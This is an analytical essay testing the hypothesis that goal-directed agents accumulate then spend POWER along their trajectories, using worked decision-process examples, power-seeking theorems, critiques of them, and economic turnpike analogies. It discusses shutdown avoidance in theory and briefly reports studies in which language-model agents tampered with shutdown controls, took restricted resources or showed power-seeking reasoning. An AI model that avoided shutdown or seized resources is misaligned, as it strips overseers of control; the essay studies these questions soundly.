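# Detecting a rise and fall of power along the trajectories of goal-directed agents

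## The hypothesis and the quantity it is about

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its power is roughly its ability to achieve goals in general. Money gives a person power in this sense because it helps with almost anything that person might want. Many researchers expect capable agents to gather power whatever their goals are. A narrower conjecture is that an agent with one fixed goal first accumulates power, by moving through situations that are useful for many goals, and then uses it up as it commits to its own goal. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, suggested this in October 2022 in reply to a reader's comment on a series of posts about power in small simulated mazes.

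It is not obvious why a measure of power should average over goals. A stock example of an AI with an arbitrary goal is the paperclip maximiser, which Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Such a machine might be useless for anything except making paperclips, yet a superhuman one would seem powerful in the ordinary sense.

Harris answered with a story in two phases. In Phase One, the maximiser accumulates power, perhaps by turning the Earth into computronium, matter arranged to do as much computing as possible. A planet-sized computer would be equally useful for maximising thumbtacks, safety pins or pencils, so Harris called it a "way station" state for all of these maximisers. In Phase Two, each maximiser pushes the world towards a different end state, and the closer it gets, the fewer options it would have left if its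 goal suddenly changed. Harris concluded that "zero POWER should be the end state of a pure X-maximizer", where POWER is a formal quantity defined below.

Harris presented this as a hypothesis, assuming that the agent pursues its terminal goal (the thing it wants for its own sake) and that the goal is stable. The reply also proposed a test, which was to run an agent several times, calculate the POWER of every state it visits, and plot the values in order. If the hypothesis is right, most of the curves should rise as the agent approaches a junction and fall as it leaves for its objective.

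### Agents and their goals

The usual mathematical setting for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, each a complete description of a situation, such as the agent's position in a maze. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to a next state either with certainty or with known probabilities. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. An absorbing state is one the agent can never leave.

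A reward function R assigns a number R(s) to each state s. It represents the agent's goal. For example, a paperclip maximiser gets high rewards in states with many paperclips. A policy is a rule for picking an action in every state, and a trajectory, or rollout, is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as the same reward now, a reward two steps away γ² times as much, and so on. With γ = 0.5, an endless stream of rewards of 1 per step adds up to only 2. With γ = 0.9 it adds up to 10, and with γ = 0.99 to 100. An agent with γ near 1 is therefore far-sighted. The optimal value V*(s) is the largest discounted total that any policy can collect from state s, averaged over any randomness.

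Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different terminal goals will find the same means useful. The plainest example is staying alive, since an agent can't make paperclips or cure diseases once it has been destroyed. Other examples are resources and information. Tarsney names Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) as the idea's most prominent advocates, and argues that many if not all of the proposed means are forms of power.

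Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into theorems about MDPs. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. They define "most" by taking any reward function and shuffling which states get which rewards. Among the shuffled versions, at least as many favour the option-rich choice as favour the other one. The theorems cover what an optimal agent tends to do at a fork and where it tends to end up, but not the order of events along the way, which is the subject of Harris's hypothesis.

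### The definition of POWER

Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state s, for an agent with discount factor γ, as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

The E is an average over reward functions drawn from a distribution that the analyst has to choose. If we place an agent in state s, and only then give it a random goal to pursue optimally, POWER is how well it does on average over such goals.

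V*(s) includes the reward for the agent's current state. No choice can change that reward, so Turner and colleagues subtract it, leaving only future rewards. The weights on those rewards are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). This sum is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so a raw total would mostly reflect how far-sighted the agent is. Multiplying by the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, makes the weights add up to 1. The result is a weighted average of future rewards, on the same scale as the rewards themselves.

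In a simple example, a start state leads to three absorbing states, A, B and C. Each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in A collects R(A) forever. After the subtraction and the scaling, its score is R(A), which averages 1/2, so A has POWER 1/2, as do B and C.

At the start state the agent knows its goal and can walk to the best exit, so its score is the largest of three random numbers. The chance that all three lie below x is x³, so the largest has an average of 3/4. (With n exits the average is n/(n + 1).) The start state therefore has POWER 3/4, whatever the discount factor.

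Suppose the agent has one particular goal, with rewards of 0.2 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.6 for C. It goes to B, and POWER falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Its prospects for its own goal stay at 0.9 per step, and it loses only the ability to serve goals it does not have. This partly answers the reader's complaint about averaging. POWER is a poor guide to whether a committed paperclip maximiser will get its paperclips, but it does fall when the agent commits to one option.

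The fall stops at 1/2, the mean reward, which is the lowest POWER any state can have in this set-up. An agent that ignored its goal and wandered about would still collect the mean reward on average, and an optimal agent cannot do worse. Harris's "zero POWER" is right only if the rewards average zero, as they would if they ran from −1 to 1. The maze experiments used rewards between 0 and 1, so their minimum is also 1/2. The hypothesis does not depend on this, but a real profile plotted on this scale will not reach zero.

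A maximiser's POWER may not fall as low as the mean reward, because that takes an irreversible commitment. If the agent settles in a state it could still leave, other goals remain within its reach and its POWER stays above the mean. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent can either stay in a state or move permanently to one neighbour, and the POWER of that state is 2/3 under the same uniform rewards.

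### Where a rise could come from

In the three-exit example, power falls but does not rise, because the agent starts at the way station. The rise is harder to explain, as the same reader recognized. In a finite life, each decision commits a person to something, so a baby should have more power than any adult, measured by raw options. Harris accepted this reasoning and proposed to test it by adding a death state that the agent enters after a fixed number of turns and can never leave.

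The objection is right that the set of reachable states never grows along a trajectory, since whatever an agent can reach tomorrow it can already reach today, by way of tomorrow's state. But POWER can still rise, because discounting makes a distant option worth less than a near one. A move can therefore raise POWER by bringing many options closer, even if it closes a few others. A gamble that pays off can also raise it. In Harris's story, computronium-Earth is already reachable from the present Earth but is a long way off, and Phase One consists of getting there.

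An agent will not necessarily take the move that raises POWER most. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of the reward functions. For the others, the higher-POWER state is a detour. The hypothesis could therefore be false even for perfectly optimal agents, so it is worth testing.

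### A version that can fail

Harris asked whether power rises and then falls along "most" trajectories, but did not define the terms precisely. Testing the claim requires defining them before looking at the curves.

Call the POWER values of the states on one trajectory, in order of time, its power profile. The whole profile must use a single discount factor and a single distribution of rewards, and it should end when the agent settles. A profile has the accumulate-then-spend shape if

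- its highest value comes after the first state and before the last one (a flat top counts as one peak);
- that peak exceeds the first value by at least a set margin, which is the rise;
- the last value lies below the peak by at least the same margin, which is the fall.

A reasonable margin would be a tenth of the gap between the highest and lowest POWER in the environment, since a fixed number would not work everywhere. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. For an agent with γ = 0.99, that is at most 0.01 per step, so even a real climb will look shallow in a world where every move can be undone. This definition allows small reversals during the rise and fall. A stricter one would require that the profile never dip before the peak or recover after it.

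"Most" can then mean more than half of all runs, with goals and starting states drawn by a stated rule. The rule for starting states matters because an agent that begins at the best junction can only lose power. Such runs count against the hypothesis as Harris worded it but are only weak evidence against the idea behind it, so a fair report would list them separately.

The test also needs a comparison, because a peak in the middle is almost no evidence by itself. Ten different numbers in random order have their maximum somewhere other than the two ends eight times out of ten. The margin filters out some of that noise, but a better check is to run an agent that acts at random from the same starting states, for the same number of steps, and count how often the shape appears. If goal-directed agents don't show it more often than random ones, the environment is producing the curve and the goal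 has little effect on it.

Lastly, the horizontal axis has to be time within one run. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) reports a rise and fall over the course of training. The share of answers with power-seeking or deceptive reasoning rose from 25% to 46% and then fell to 12% across successive versions of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think. Each point on that curve is a different version of the model, so the curve doesn't show what one agent does between the start and end of a task.

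### Shape, measurement and danger

Whether the shape occurs is a question about environments and optimal behaviour, and in a small MDP a computer can settle it. Whether anyone can measure it elsewhere is much less clear. The formula calls for the optimal value of every visited state under many different goals, and hence for a full map of the environment. It also assumes perfect play. Turner and colleagues point out the awkward consequence that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, although nobody would say that a person holding a lottery form has the power to win. They offer a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. An analyst who uses it has to find out what the agent knows. (Empowerment, a rival measure from information theory, avoids averaging over goals but has difficulties of its own.)

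The analyst's choices can also create or remove a rise and fall in the curve. Turner and colleagues note that a distribution which puts all reward on an absorbing state gives that state the maximum POWER. In a more general setting, Tarsney proves that without information about an agent's final goals, no notion of power that fits instrumental convergence can rank every pair of options. POWER ranks all states, but only by assuming which goals are likely.

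POWER also depends on how the world is divided into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing an agent's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can roam but never leave. In the three-exit example, exit C could be replaced with nine such states, with the agent free to stay in any of them or move between them. For a very far-sighted agent, POWER is then about 11/12 at the start and 9/10 in Dreamland. The drop on entering shrinks from 0.25 to less than 0.02, though the agent is confined just as permanently.

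Whether an agent is dangerous is a separate question. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will actually pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The first claim does not imply the second. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, for example, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank. A power profile bears on the first two claims at most. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides some direct evidence on the second. It found shortcuts such as tampering with shutdown controls or taking restricted resources in 86 of 1,680 runs by language model agents, but this count does not show whether power rose and fell during a run.

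Someone who walks to a railway station and takes a train to a village with no return service has a clear accumulate-then-spend profile but is not a threat to anyone. An agent that kept gathering power and never spent it would show no fall, and might well be more worrying.

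## Small decision problems in which the shape can be derived

A world with six states is enough to produce an accumulate-then-spend profile, and small enough that the whole curve can be derived with arithmetic. The agent begins in a start state with two exits. One leads to an absorbing state, A. The other leads to a hub, H, from which the agent can move to any of three other absorbing states. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent knows all the rewards before it moves.

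H is in the same position as the start state of the earlier three-exit example, so its POWER is 0.75 at every discount factor. A and the three final states have 0.5 each. The start takes a little more work. As before, an agent that goes to A scores R(A), the weighted average of its future rewards. An agent that goes through H collects R(H) once and then the best of the three final rewards forever. The first step has weight 1 − γ and all the later ones together have weight γ, so the score is

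X = (1 − γ) · R(H) + γ · (best of the three final rewards)

The agent takes whichever of R(A) and X is larger. Since R(A) is uniform, it exceeds a given X with probability 1 − X, and its average is then (1 + X)/2. With probability X it falls short, and the agent gets X. Together these come to (1 + X²)/2, and averaging over all goals gives

POWER(start) = E[(1 + X²)/2] = 2/3 + γ/24 + 11γ²/120

The share of goals that send the agent through H is the average of X, which is 1/2 + γ/4.

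At γ = 0.5, the start has a POWER of 0.710. For the 62.5% of goals that lead through H, POWER therefore goes from 0.710 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. For the rest, it goes straight from 0.710 to 0.5. The rise of 0.040 exceeds the margin set earlier, which is 0.025 here, a tenth of the gap between the highest and lowest POWER. Harris's hypothesis therefore holds for this tree at this discount factor, but not at every discount factor.

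| Discount factor | POWER at the start | Change on entering H | Share of goals through H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.672 | +0.078 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.710 | +0.040 | 62.5% |
| 0.753 | 0.750 | 0 | 68.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.778 | −0.028 | 72.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.798 | −0.048 | 74.8% |
| approaching 1 | 0.800 | −0.050 | 75% |

More far-sighted agents choose the hub more often, yet they gain less by entering it. For a very patient agent a step of delay costs almost nothing, so at the start it already has all four final states at its disposal, and the best of four uniform rewards averages 0.8. Entering H gives up A. An impatient agent at the start gets little benefit from anything beyond H, and moving to H puts three exits within one step. The two effects cancel at γ ≈ 0.753, and above that value every route only falls. (With the margin, the shape already fails at about 0.60.)

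An agent that flips a coin at the start would enter H half the time and then trace the same curve. At γ = 0.5, goal-directed agents show the shape in 62.5% of runs and random agents in 50%, so most of the effect comes from the layout of the tree.

The shape of the plot also depends on which discount factor the analyst uses. Three quarters of agents with γ = 0.99 go through the hub. Their POWER falls at every step when plotted with their own discount factor, but all of the same runs show a rise and a fall when plotted with γ = 0.5.

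### A limit on how fast POWER can rise

The hub tree is not a special case. In any MDP there is a ceiling on how much POWER can be expected to rise in one step, and the ceiling comes down as the agent becomes more far-sighted. The proof needs only the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for optimal values. It sets the optimal value of a state equal to the state's own reward plus γ times the expected optimal value of the next state, provided that the agent takes the best action. No other action does better, so for every action

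V*(s) − R(s) ≥ γ · E[V*(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and E averages over any randomness in where the action leads. Now average both sides over goals and multiply by (1 − γ)/γ. The left side becomes POWER(s). On the right, the average of V*(s′) has two parts: the mean reward m for being in s′, and the future, which is POWER(s′) times γ/(1 − γ). This gives

POWER(s) ≥ γ · E[POWER(s′)] + (1 − γ) · m

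and, after rearranging,

E[POWER(s′)] − POWER(s) ≤ (1 − γ) · (E[POWER(s′)] − m)

With uniform rewards, the mean reward is 1/2 and POWER never exceeds 1, so at γ = 0.99 the inequality limits the expected rise in POWER to 0.005 per step, whichever action the agent takes.

A fall in power has no comparable limit. The step from the hub to a final state lowers power by 0.25 at every discount factor, because the agent can't reverse it. A far-sighted agent's power can therefore drop in a single step, even though it can rise only slowly.

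A slow rise in POWER can still become large over many steps. If all states have the same mean reward, a state's surplus can be defined as the amount by which its POWER exceeds that mean. By the inequality, the expected surplus can then grow by a factor of at most 1/γ per step. At γ = 0.99 this is growth of about 1%, so doubling the surplus takes at least 69 steps. For example, a one-way corridor of 100 steps might lead to a hub with three exits. With the same γ, POWER rises from about 0.59 at the entrance to 0.75 at the hub, then falls to 0.5 at the exit. Every run has this rise and fall, although the agent makes no choice until the last step and a random agent would produce exactly the same pattern.

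The earlier result about reversible moves, Proposition 5.5 of Turner and colleagues, follows from applying the inequality in both directions. If the agent can go from s to s′ and back, neither step can lower POWER much, because the return step would then have to raise it by the same amount. With independent uniform rewards, the limit on the change is half the limit of 1 − γ given earlier, which is again 0.005 at γ = 0.99.

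The same reasoning covers moves that take longer to undo. If the agent can be sure of getting back within k steps, a move leaves it with at least a fraction γᵏ of its surplus. At γ = 0.99, a single move that removes more than half of the surplus must take at least 69 steps to reverse, if the agent can reverse it at all. A sudden drop in a far-sighted agent's profile therefore means that the agent has made a move that is hard to undo, which could be a commitment to a goal or an accident such as falling down a well.

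### Options that only shrink

The reader who prompted Harris's hypothesis argued that a person's options only shrink over a lifetime. This is right for a perfectly patient and perfectly competent agent, because the ceiling on any rise in expected POWER approaches zero as γ approaches 1.

A different measure of power gives the same result. Tarsney works with decision trees in which only the final outcome matters. In the simplest of four definitions, one position is at least as powerful as another if it offers every lottery over outcomes that the other offers. An agent choosing between two branches can already get any lottery available after either one by planning to take that branch. So on this definition, a choice can reduce power or leave it unchanged, and only chance events can increase it.

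A rise in POWER must therefore come from something this picture leaves out. In the hub tree it comes from time, which can produce a rise and fall even in a life that ends. Harris proposed a death-state experiment in *Summary of the sequence*, and a simple version can be worked out without a computer. Suppose someone lives for 70 turns, has no choices for the first 20, and then picks the best of three activities every turn. Death is an absorbing state with a random reward like any other. At γ = 0.95, POWER is 0.58 at birth, 0.73 at age 20, 0.60 at age 60 and 0.5 at death.

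The set of possible lives never grew along the way. POWER rose because the free years were getting closer, then fell because death was approaching. None of it was spent by committing to a goal. The curve is again flatter for a patient agent. At γ = 0.99, POWER rises only from 0.58 to 0.60 before it declines, because the endless period after death outweighs the 70 turns before it.

Luck can also produce the rise, because the ceiling applies to expected POWER and a gamble can turn out well. Suppose the only exit from the start leads to a three-exit hub with probability 0.8 and to a dead end with probability 0.2. At γ = 0.99 the start has a POWER of 0.698. In four runs out of five, POWER then goes from 0.698 to 0.75 to 0.5. The rise of 0.052 is more than ten times what any agent could expect to gain in one step. The shape appears in most runs of this very far-sighted agent, but it shows only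 that the agent survived an early danger. An analyst who discarded the failed runs would find the shape in every remaining run.

Growing ability is a third source, but only under the variant of POWER that replaces perfect play with the best policy the agent knows. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment. Half of its actions lead left, where there are two final states that are easy to find. The other half lead right, where there are three, but two of them each require one particular action out of a number written as 1 followed by ten billion zeros.

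With uniform rewards and extreme patience, the agent's POWER at the start is 1/2 while it acts at random. At the same position, its POWER rises to 3/4 once it can reach the three easy final states at will, and would rise to 5/6 if it ever found the other two. Which direction leaves more options also depends on what the agent knows. The partly informed agent has two usable options on the left and one on the right, while the fully informed agent has two on the left and three on the right. An analyst who assumes perfect play could therefore record a loss of power where the agent, given what it knows, has gained some.

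### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues prove that optimal agents tend to seek power. The hub tree shows why their theorems do not guarantee a rise in power along a trajectory.

The theorems count goals by shuffling rewards among states. If a very patient agent prefers A under some goal, then A has the highest of the four final rewards. Swapping A's reward with that of any of the three final states beyond H produces a goal that sends the agent through H. Each goal that leads the agent to A therefore has three counterparts that lead it to H, so the agent chooses H in three quarters of the shuffles. The argument doesn't require rewards to be uniformly distributed.

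Their general result for this case concerns agents that maximise average reward per step, the limit in which γ reaches 1. If one set of final states (or of cycles in which the agent could stay) contains a relabelled copy of another, and the sets are suitably separate, the agent ends up in the larger set under most goals. An agent that has been shut down is in a single state that it can't leave, so under most goals it does better to avoid shutdown when it could settle elsewhere. In Pac-Man, for example, suppose a ghost is about to catch the player on the left. Going left leads only to the "game over" screen, while going right leaves thousands of cycles open. Going right is therefore better under most reward functions, including those unrelated to the game's score.

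For discount factors below 1, the conditions are stricter. One branch must contain a copy of the other that matches it step for step. The hub tree does not meet this requirement because the route to a final state through H is one step longer than the route to A.

So in the limit where the theorem covers the hub tree, no agent's POWER rises. The agent goes to H under three quarters of goals, and under all of them its POWER falls from 0.8 to 0.75 to 0.5. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Turner and colleagues define power-seeking by comparing the available actions with one another, and the POWER of the state the agent is leaving doesn't enter the comparison. Going to H seeks more power than going to A, since 0.75 is more than 0.5.

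The theorems do suggest that many goals favour postponing the steepest falls in power. A curve that stays flat for a long time and then drops would be compatible with them. They also don't determine the route an agent takes. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could stand idle in the centre of a room. Their result implies that such robots tend not to stay on that spot forever, but it doesn't rule out their passing through it as a way station.

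### The trade-school example

*Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019) uses a choice of schools to illustrate the earlier environment in which two thirds of goals skip the state with more POWER. TurnTrout is the pen name of Alexander Turner, the theorems' lead author. College leads to a choice of two careers, and trade school leads to a third. Trade-school graduates can still go to college afterwards, so trade school gives access to all three careers, but it is worth attending only for goals that favour the third.

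The mismatch arises because POWER is the mean of how well an agent can do across goals, while popularity, which the theorems describe, is the number of goals that favour each action. An extra option can raise the mean even when it doesn't help with most goals.

TurnTrout conceded that the example "kills any hope" of a theorem that agents seek out the future states with the most power. Where an agent should go depends on where it starts, and some powerful states are too far out of the way.

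An agent can show a rise and fall in POWER without maximising POWER along the way, and it can move to the most powerful next state without showing a rise. Suppose that only careers have a reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and that γ = 0.85. Every career is two steps from the start. POWER is 0.638 at the start, 0.667 at college, 0.681 at trade school and 0.5 at each career. Under two thirds of goals, the agent chooses college even though trade school has more POWER, and its POWER still rises from 0.638 to 0.667 before falling to 0.5. As γ approaches 1, POWER approaches 0.75 at both the start and trade school and stays at 0.667 at college, so it doesn't rise on the way to either school.

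In the discussion under the post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested that gaining power may be more robust than heading directly for a goal when the agent's model of the world is inaccurate or circumstances change, because a well-connected state leaves room for rerouting. TurnTrout agreed that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent that can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither gave a proof. If they are right, real agents, which plan imperfectly, could take the detour through trade school more often than the results for optimal agents imply, and the shape could be more common in practice than in solved examples.

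### From counting goals to predicting agents

So far "most goals" has meant most goals in a uniform draw, or most shuffles of a given goal. Nobody builds agents that way, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the paper with the Dreamland example, makes this one of its main objections. Thorstad imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. This agent will shut itself down, even though most shuffles of its values would favour staying on.

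Thorstad uses a comparison to reject the reply that the agent could easily have ended up with one of the shuffled goals if its training had gone slightly differently. Someone who helps an old lady across the street was not close to wanting to rob her instead. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things they could have done increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, but it hardly makes crime more likely.

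This seems right about the counting, and Turner and colleagues accept part of it. They note that some shuffles are likelier than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They still worry that it may be hard to find reward functions that do not encourage harmful power-seeking, but this is a claim about engineering, and the theorems do not establish it. Thorstad also points out that the theorems mainly concern avoiding shutdown. Shutdown avoidance would matter if an agent were already pursuing human disempowerment, but it is not an argument that agents will pursue disempowerment.

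The objection also applies to Harris's hypothesis. The figure of 62.5% for the hub tree assumes that goals are drawn uniformly. If a developer reliably trains agents to want A, none of them will pass through the hub, whereas almost all of them will if the training favours one of the states beyond it. Whether "most" trajectories have the shape therefore depends on which agents people build, as well as on the environment.

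Tarsney proved that power can't always rank two options when the agent's goals are unknown. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets each of the others with probability 1/3. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, where it succeeds with probability 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that only wants one outcome prefers the second, where it succeeds with probability 1/2 rather than 1/3. If rewards are independent and uniform on [0, 1], the average best result is exactly 0.6 in both positions, so a slight change in the assumed distribution of goals can make a move from one to the other count as a rise or a fall in power.

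The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney shows that no expected-utility maximiser would rather be in any other position, and that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Predictions from instrumental convergence are therefore more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining such power. They could have little value for predicting the behaviour of agents in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things worth having, such as a quiet private life.

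The hub tree gives the same result if H has so many exits that the best of them is almost certain to be worth nearly 1. At γ = 0.85, the agent goes through the hub for about 92.5% of goals, and POWER rises from 0.929 to almost 1 before falling to 0.5. The rise of 0.071 is close to the ceiling of 0.075. With only three exits, the same agent starts at 0.768 and loses POWER when it enters the hub. Harris's example of a planet-sized computer is a hub with many exits, so his hypothesis is most likely to hold for very capable agents, provided they put at least some weight on getting results soon.

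### Trained agents

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) is an attempt to bring the theorems closer to agents that people actually train. It starts from the fact that training usually leaves an agent's goal underdetermined. Its example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end would both have produced perfect behaviour in training.

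Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the trained behaviour is optimal, and they assume that the agent learns one of them at random. The agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. Training put no constraint on the rewards of the states it can now reach, so shuffling those rewards among the states always gives another reward function in the set.

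In the model, the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once but can return repeatedly to a recurrent state. If γ is high enough, the discounted number of visits to a recurrent state exceeds 1. If a goal then makes shutdown optimal, shutdown must have a higher reward than the recurrent state, and swapping the two rewards makes shutdown suboptimal. With n recurrent states that meet the condition, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown. For nine such states, that is at least 90%. As γ rises, more states qualify and the share grows.

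In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the assumption that all training-compatible goals are equally likely. This assumption implies that an agent which learned not to steal goats or garden snakes has learned nothing about whether to steal an unattended albino snake, because training never included that exact situation. Modern systems generalise from features such as theft and danger, often reliably. Thorstad grants that training may include too few shutdown requests, but points out that the theorem isn't evidence of this.

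The CoinRun result is evidence against a random draw. The formal definition does not constrain the reward of unseen states, so the compatible set includes goals of standing on any spot in the new levels. Such goals greatly outnumber the goals of reaching the coin or the end of the level. A uniform draw would therefore almost never produce the agent that researchers observed, which kept a recognisable habit from training.

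A defender could fairly reply that the theorem is meant to predict only that an agent will avoid shutdown, and that an agent needs to stay on whether it wants the coin or the end of the level. But the support for that prediction then comes from the ordinary argument that survival helps with these particular goals, and the count of shuffled rewards adds little to it.

Krakovna and Kramar's simplifying assumptions include the random draw, a high discount factor, and that the agent learns a goal at all. A trained network might instead have a collection of habits whose influence changes with the situation, so that no single reward function describes it well. Harris's two phases require a stable goal, so there may be no point at which such a network switches from accumulating power to spending it.

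## Savers, growing economies and people finding their way

People with savings and a limited time to use them also accumulate and then spend, which people don't usually regard as sinister. Suppose a saver has 100 units of grain and ten periods to live. Each period, the saver eats some of the grain, and the rest grows by 20% before the next period. Eating c units gives satisfaction log c, so every doubling of a meal adds the same amount of satisfaction. The saver wants the highest total satisfaction over the ten periods and has no use for grain after that.

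Working backwards gives the best plan. With one period left, the saver should eat everything, for a total of log k, where k is the stock. Now suppose that with n − 1 periods left the best total is (n − 1) · log k plus a constant, as it is when n − 1 = 1. A saver with n periods left who eats c passes on 1.2(k − c), so the total is

log c + (n − 1) · log(k − c) + a constant

This is highest where 1/c = (n − 1)/(k − c), which gives c = k/n. Putting that back into the formula gives n · log k plus a constant, so the same reasoning can be repeated, adding one period at a time, up to ten. The rule is to eat 1/n of the stock when n periods remain.

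| Periods left | Stock | Eaten | Largest final meal still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 516 |
| 9 | 108 | 12 | 464 |
| 8 | 115.2 | 14.4 | 413 |
| 7 | 121.0 | 17.3 | 361 |
| 6 | 124.4 | 20.7 | 310 |
| 5 | 124.4 | 24.9 | 258 |
| 4 | 119.4 | 29.9 | 206 |
| 3 | 107.5 | 35.8 | 155 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 43.0 | 103 |
| 1 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 52 |
| 0 | 0 | | 0 |

Each period multiplies the stock by 1.2(n − 1)/n, so the stock grows only while more than six periods remain. When it peaks therefore depends on the growth rate and the deadline. At 5% growth, the same saver's stock would fall from the start, because over ten periods the stock rises only if growth exceeds one ninth, or about 11%. With 20% growth and a hundred periods, the stock would rise for 94 of them, from 100 to about 166 million.

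The last column shows what the saver could eat in the final period if they ate nothing until then. It falls by the same amount every period, even while the stock is rising. As in the earlier discussion, the saver's options only shrink, because anything they can do with 124.4 units and five periods left was already possible with 100 units and ten periods left. The stock can rise because it measures only the resources in hand, not the time left to use them, so a rise and fall in someone's resources does not by itself show a rise and fall in POWER.

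The fall comes from the deadline. A saver with no last period and a discount factor of 0.9 would consume a tenth of the stock each period, and the stock would grow by 8% a period forever.

### The turnpike

The saver earns 20% however large the stock becomes. If returns diminish as the stock grows, the peak can flatten into a long plateau. Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, trace the observation of such plateaus to Frank Ramsey in 1928 and John von Neumann in 1938. The name "turnpike", an American word for a highway, comes from a 1958 book by Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow. They compared the best path for a growing economy to a long car journey. If the trip is long enough, "it will always pay to get on to the turnpike", even if that adds some distance at either end.

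*Dissipativity and optimal control* (Grüne, 2021) gives a small example. An investor with capital x receives 5x^0.34 at the end of the period, decides how much to reinvest and consumes the rest. Satisfaction is again the logarithm of consumption. An investor who kept the capital constant would consume 5x^0.34 − x each period. The best steady state is x ≈ 2.23, where this consumption is largest because one more unit of capital returns exactly one unit.

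If the investor starts with 0.5 and has ten periods, the best plan takes the capital through 0.5, 1.34, 1.88, 2.11, 2.19, 2.21, 2.21, 2.17, 2.04, 1.62 and finally 0. The best plan for twenty periods begins and ends in almost the same way as the ten-period plan, and keeps the capital at about 2.2 for the ten extra periods. Control theorists call the three parts of such a path the entry arc, the turnpike and the leaving arc.

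Grüne proves that the middle must be long by comparing losses. Suppose each period spent more than a given distance from the best steady state, the turnpike, loses at least δ relative to a period spent there, apart from a one-off gain of at most B from running the system down. This assumption is called strict dissipativity. A planner who goes to the steady state and stays there loses at most A on the way. An optimal plan can't do worse than that, so it spends at most (A + B)/δ periods away from the turnpike, however long the horizon is. The assumption also explains why the path usually has a single plateau, since leaving the steady state and coming back loses more than staying.

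For linear systems with quadratic costs, Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, prove a sharper version. If the system can be steered to any state, its distance from the steady state at time t of a journey of length T is at most a constant times

e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T − t))

where ν is a positive number that depends on the system. The first term is the fading influence of the starting point, and the second is the growing influence of the end. With ν = 1 and T = 20, their sum halfway through is less than 0.0001.

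The entry arc requires that the system can reach the steady state with a bounded loss and that the horizon is long enough to make up for that loss. The plateau requires that no other way of running the system forever has a better average. The leaving arc appears only if the end of the problem gives the planner a reason to leave the steady state.

Faulwasser and Grüne show this with a fishery whose best steady density of fish is 2.75. If the density starts at 0.5, the best plan is to stop fishing until it reaches 2.75, hold it there, and fish as hard as possible at the end. If it starts at 4.5, the best plan also starts with hard fishing, so the density only falls or stays level. A second version has different costs and also rewards the planner for fish left at the end, and the density then finishes with another rise. A third version has a plateau at 3.64 and requires a final density of 3,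 so the density has to fall. If the required final state were the steady state itself, the planner would have no reason to leave it.

The detour isn't always worth taking. According to the 1958 passage, which Trélat and Zuazua quote, "the best route may not touch the turnpike" for a short trip between two places far from the highway. Grüne's investor, starting with 0.5 and having only two periods, would go to 1.00 and then to 0, never coming near 2.23. Likewise, an agent that starts close to its goal may have little reason to accumulate anything first.

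Without a deadline, there may be no leaving arc. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2012) surveys results for problems with no deadline in which the planner discounts the future. Under suitable conditions, a sufficiently patient planner's path converges to a steady state and stays there, but the outcome depends critically on the discount factor and the initial stock. In Grüne's example, an investor with no deadline and a starting capital of 1 would build it up to about 1.90 at a discount factor of 0.9, but run it down to about 0.78 at a discount factor of 0.5. Patience therefore makes the rise in capital larger, whereas it removed the rise in POWER in the hub tree.

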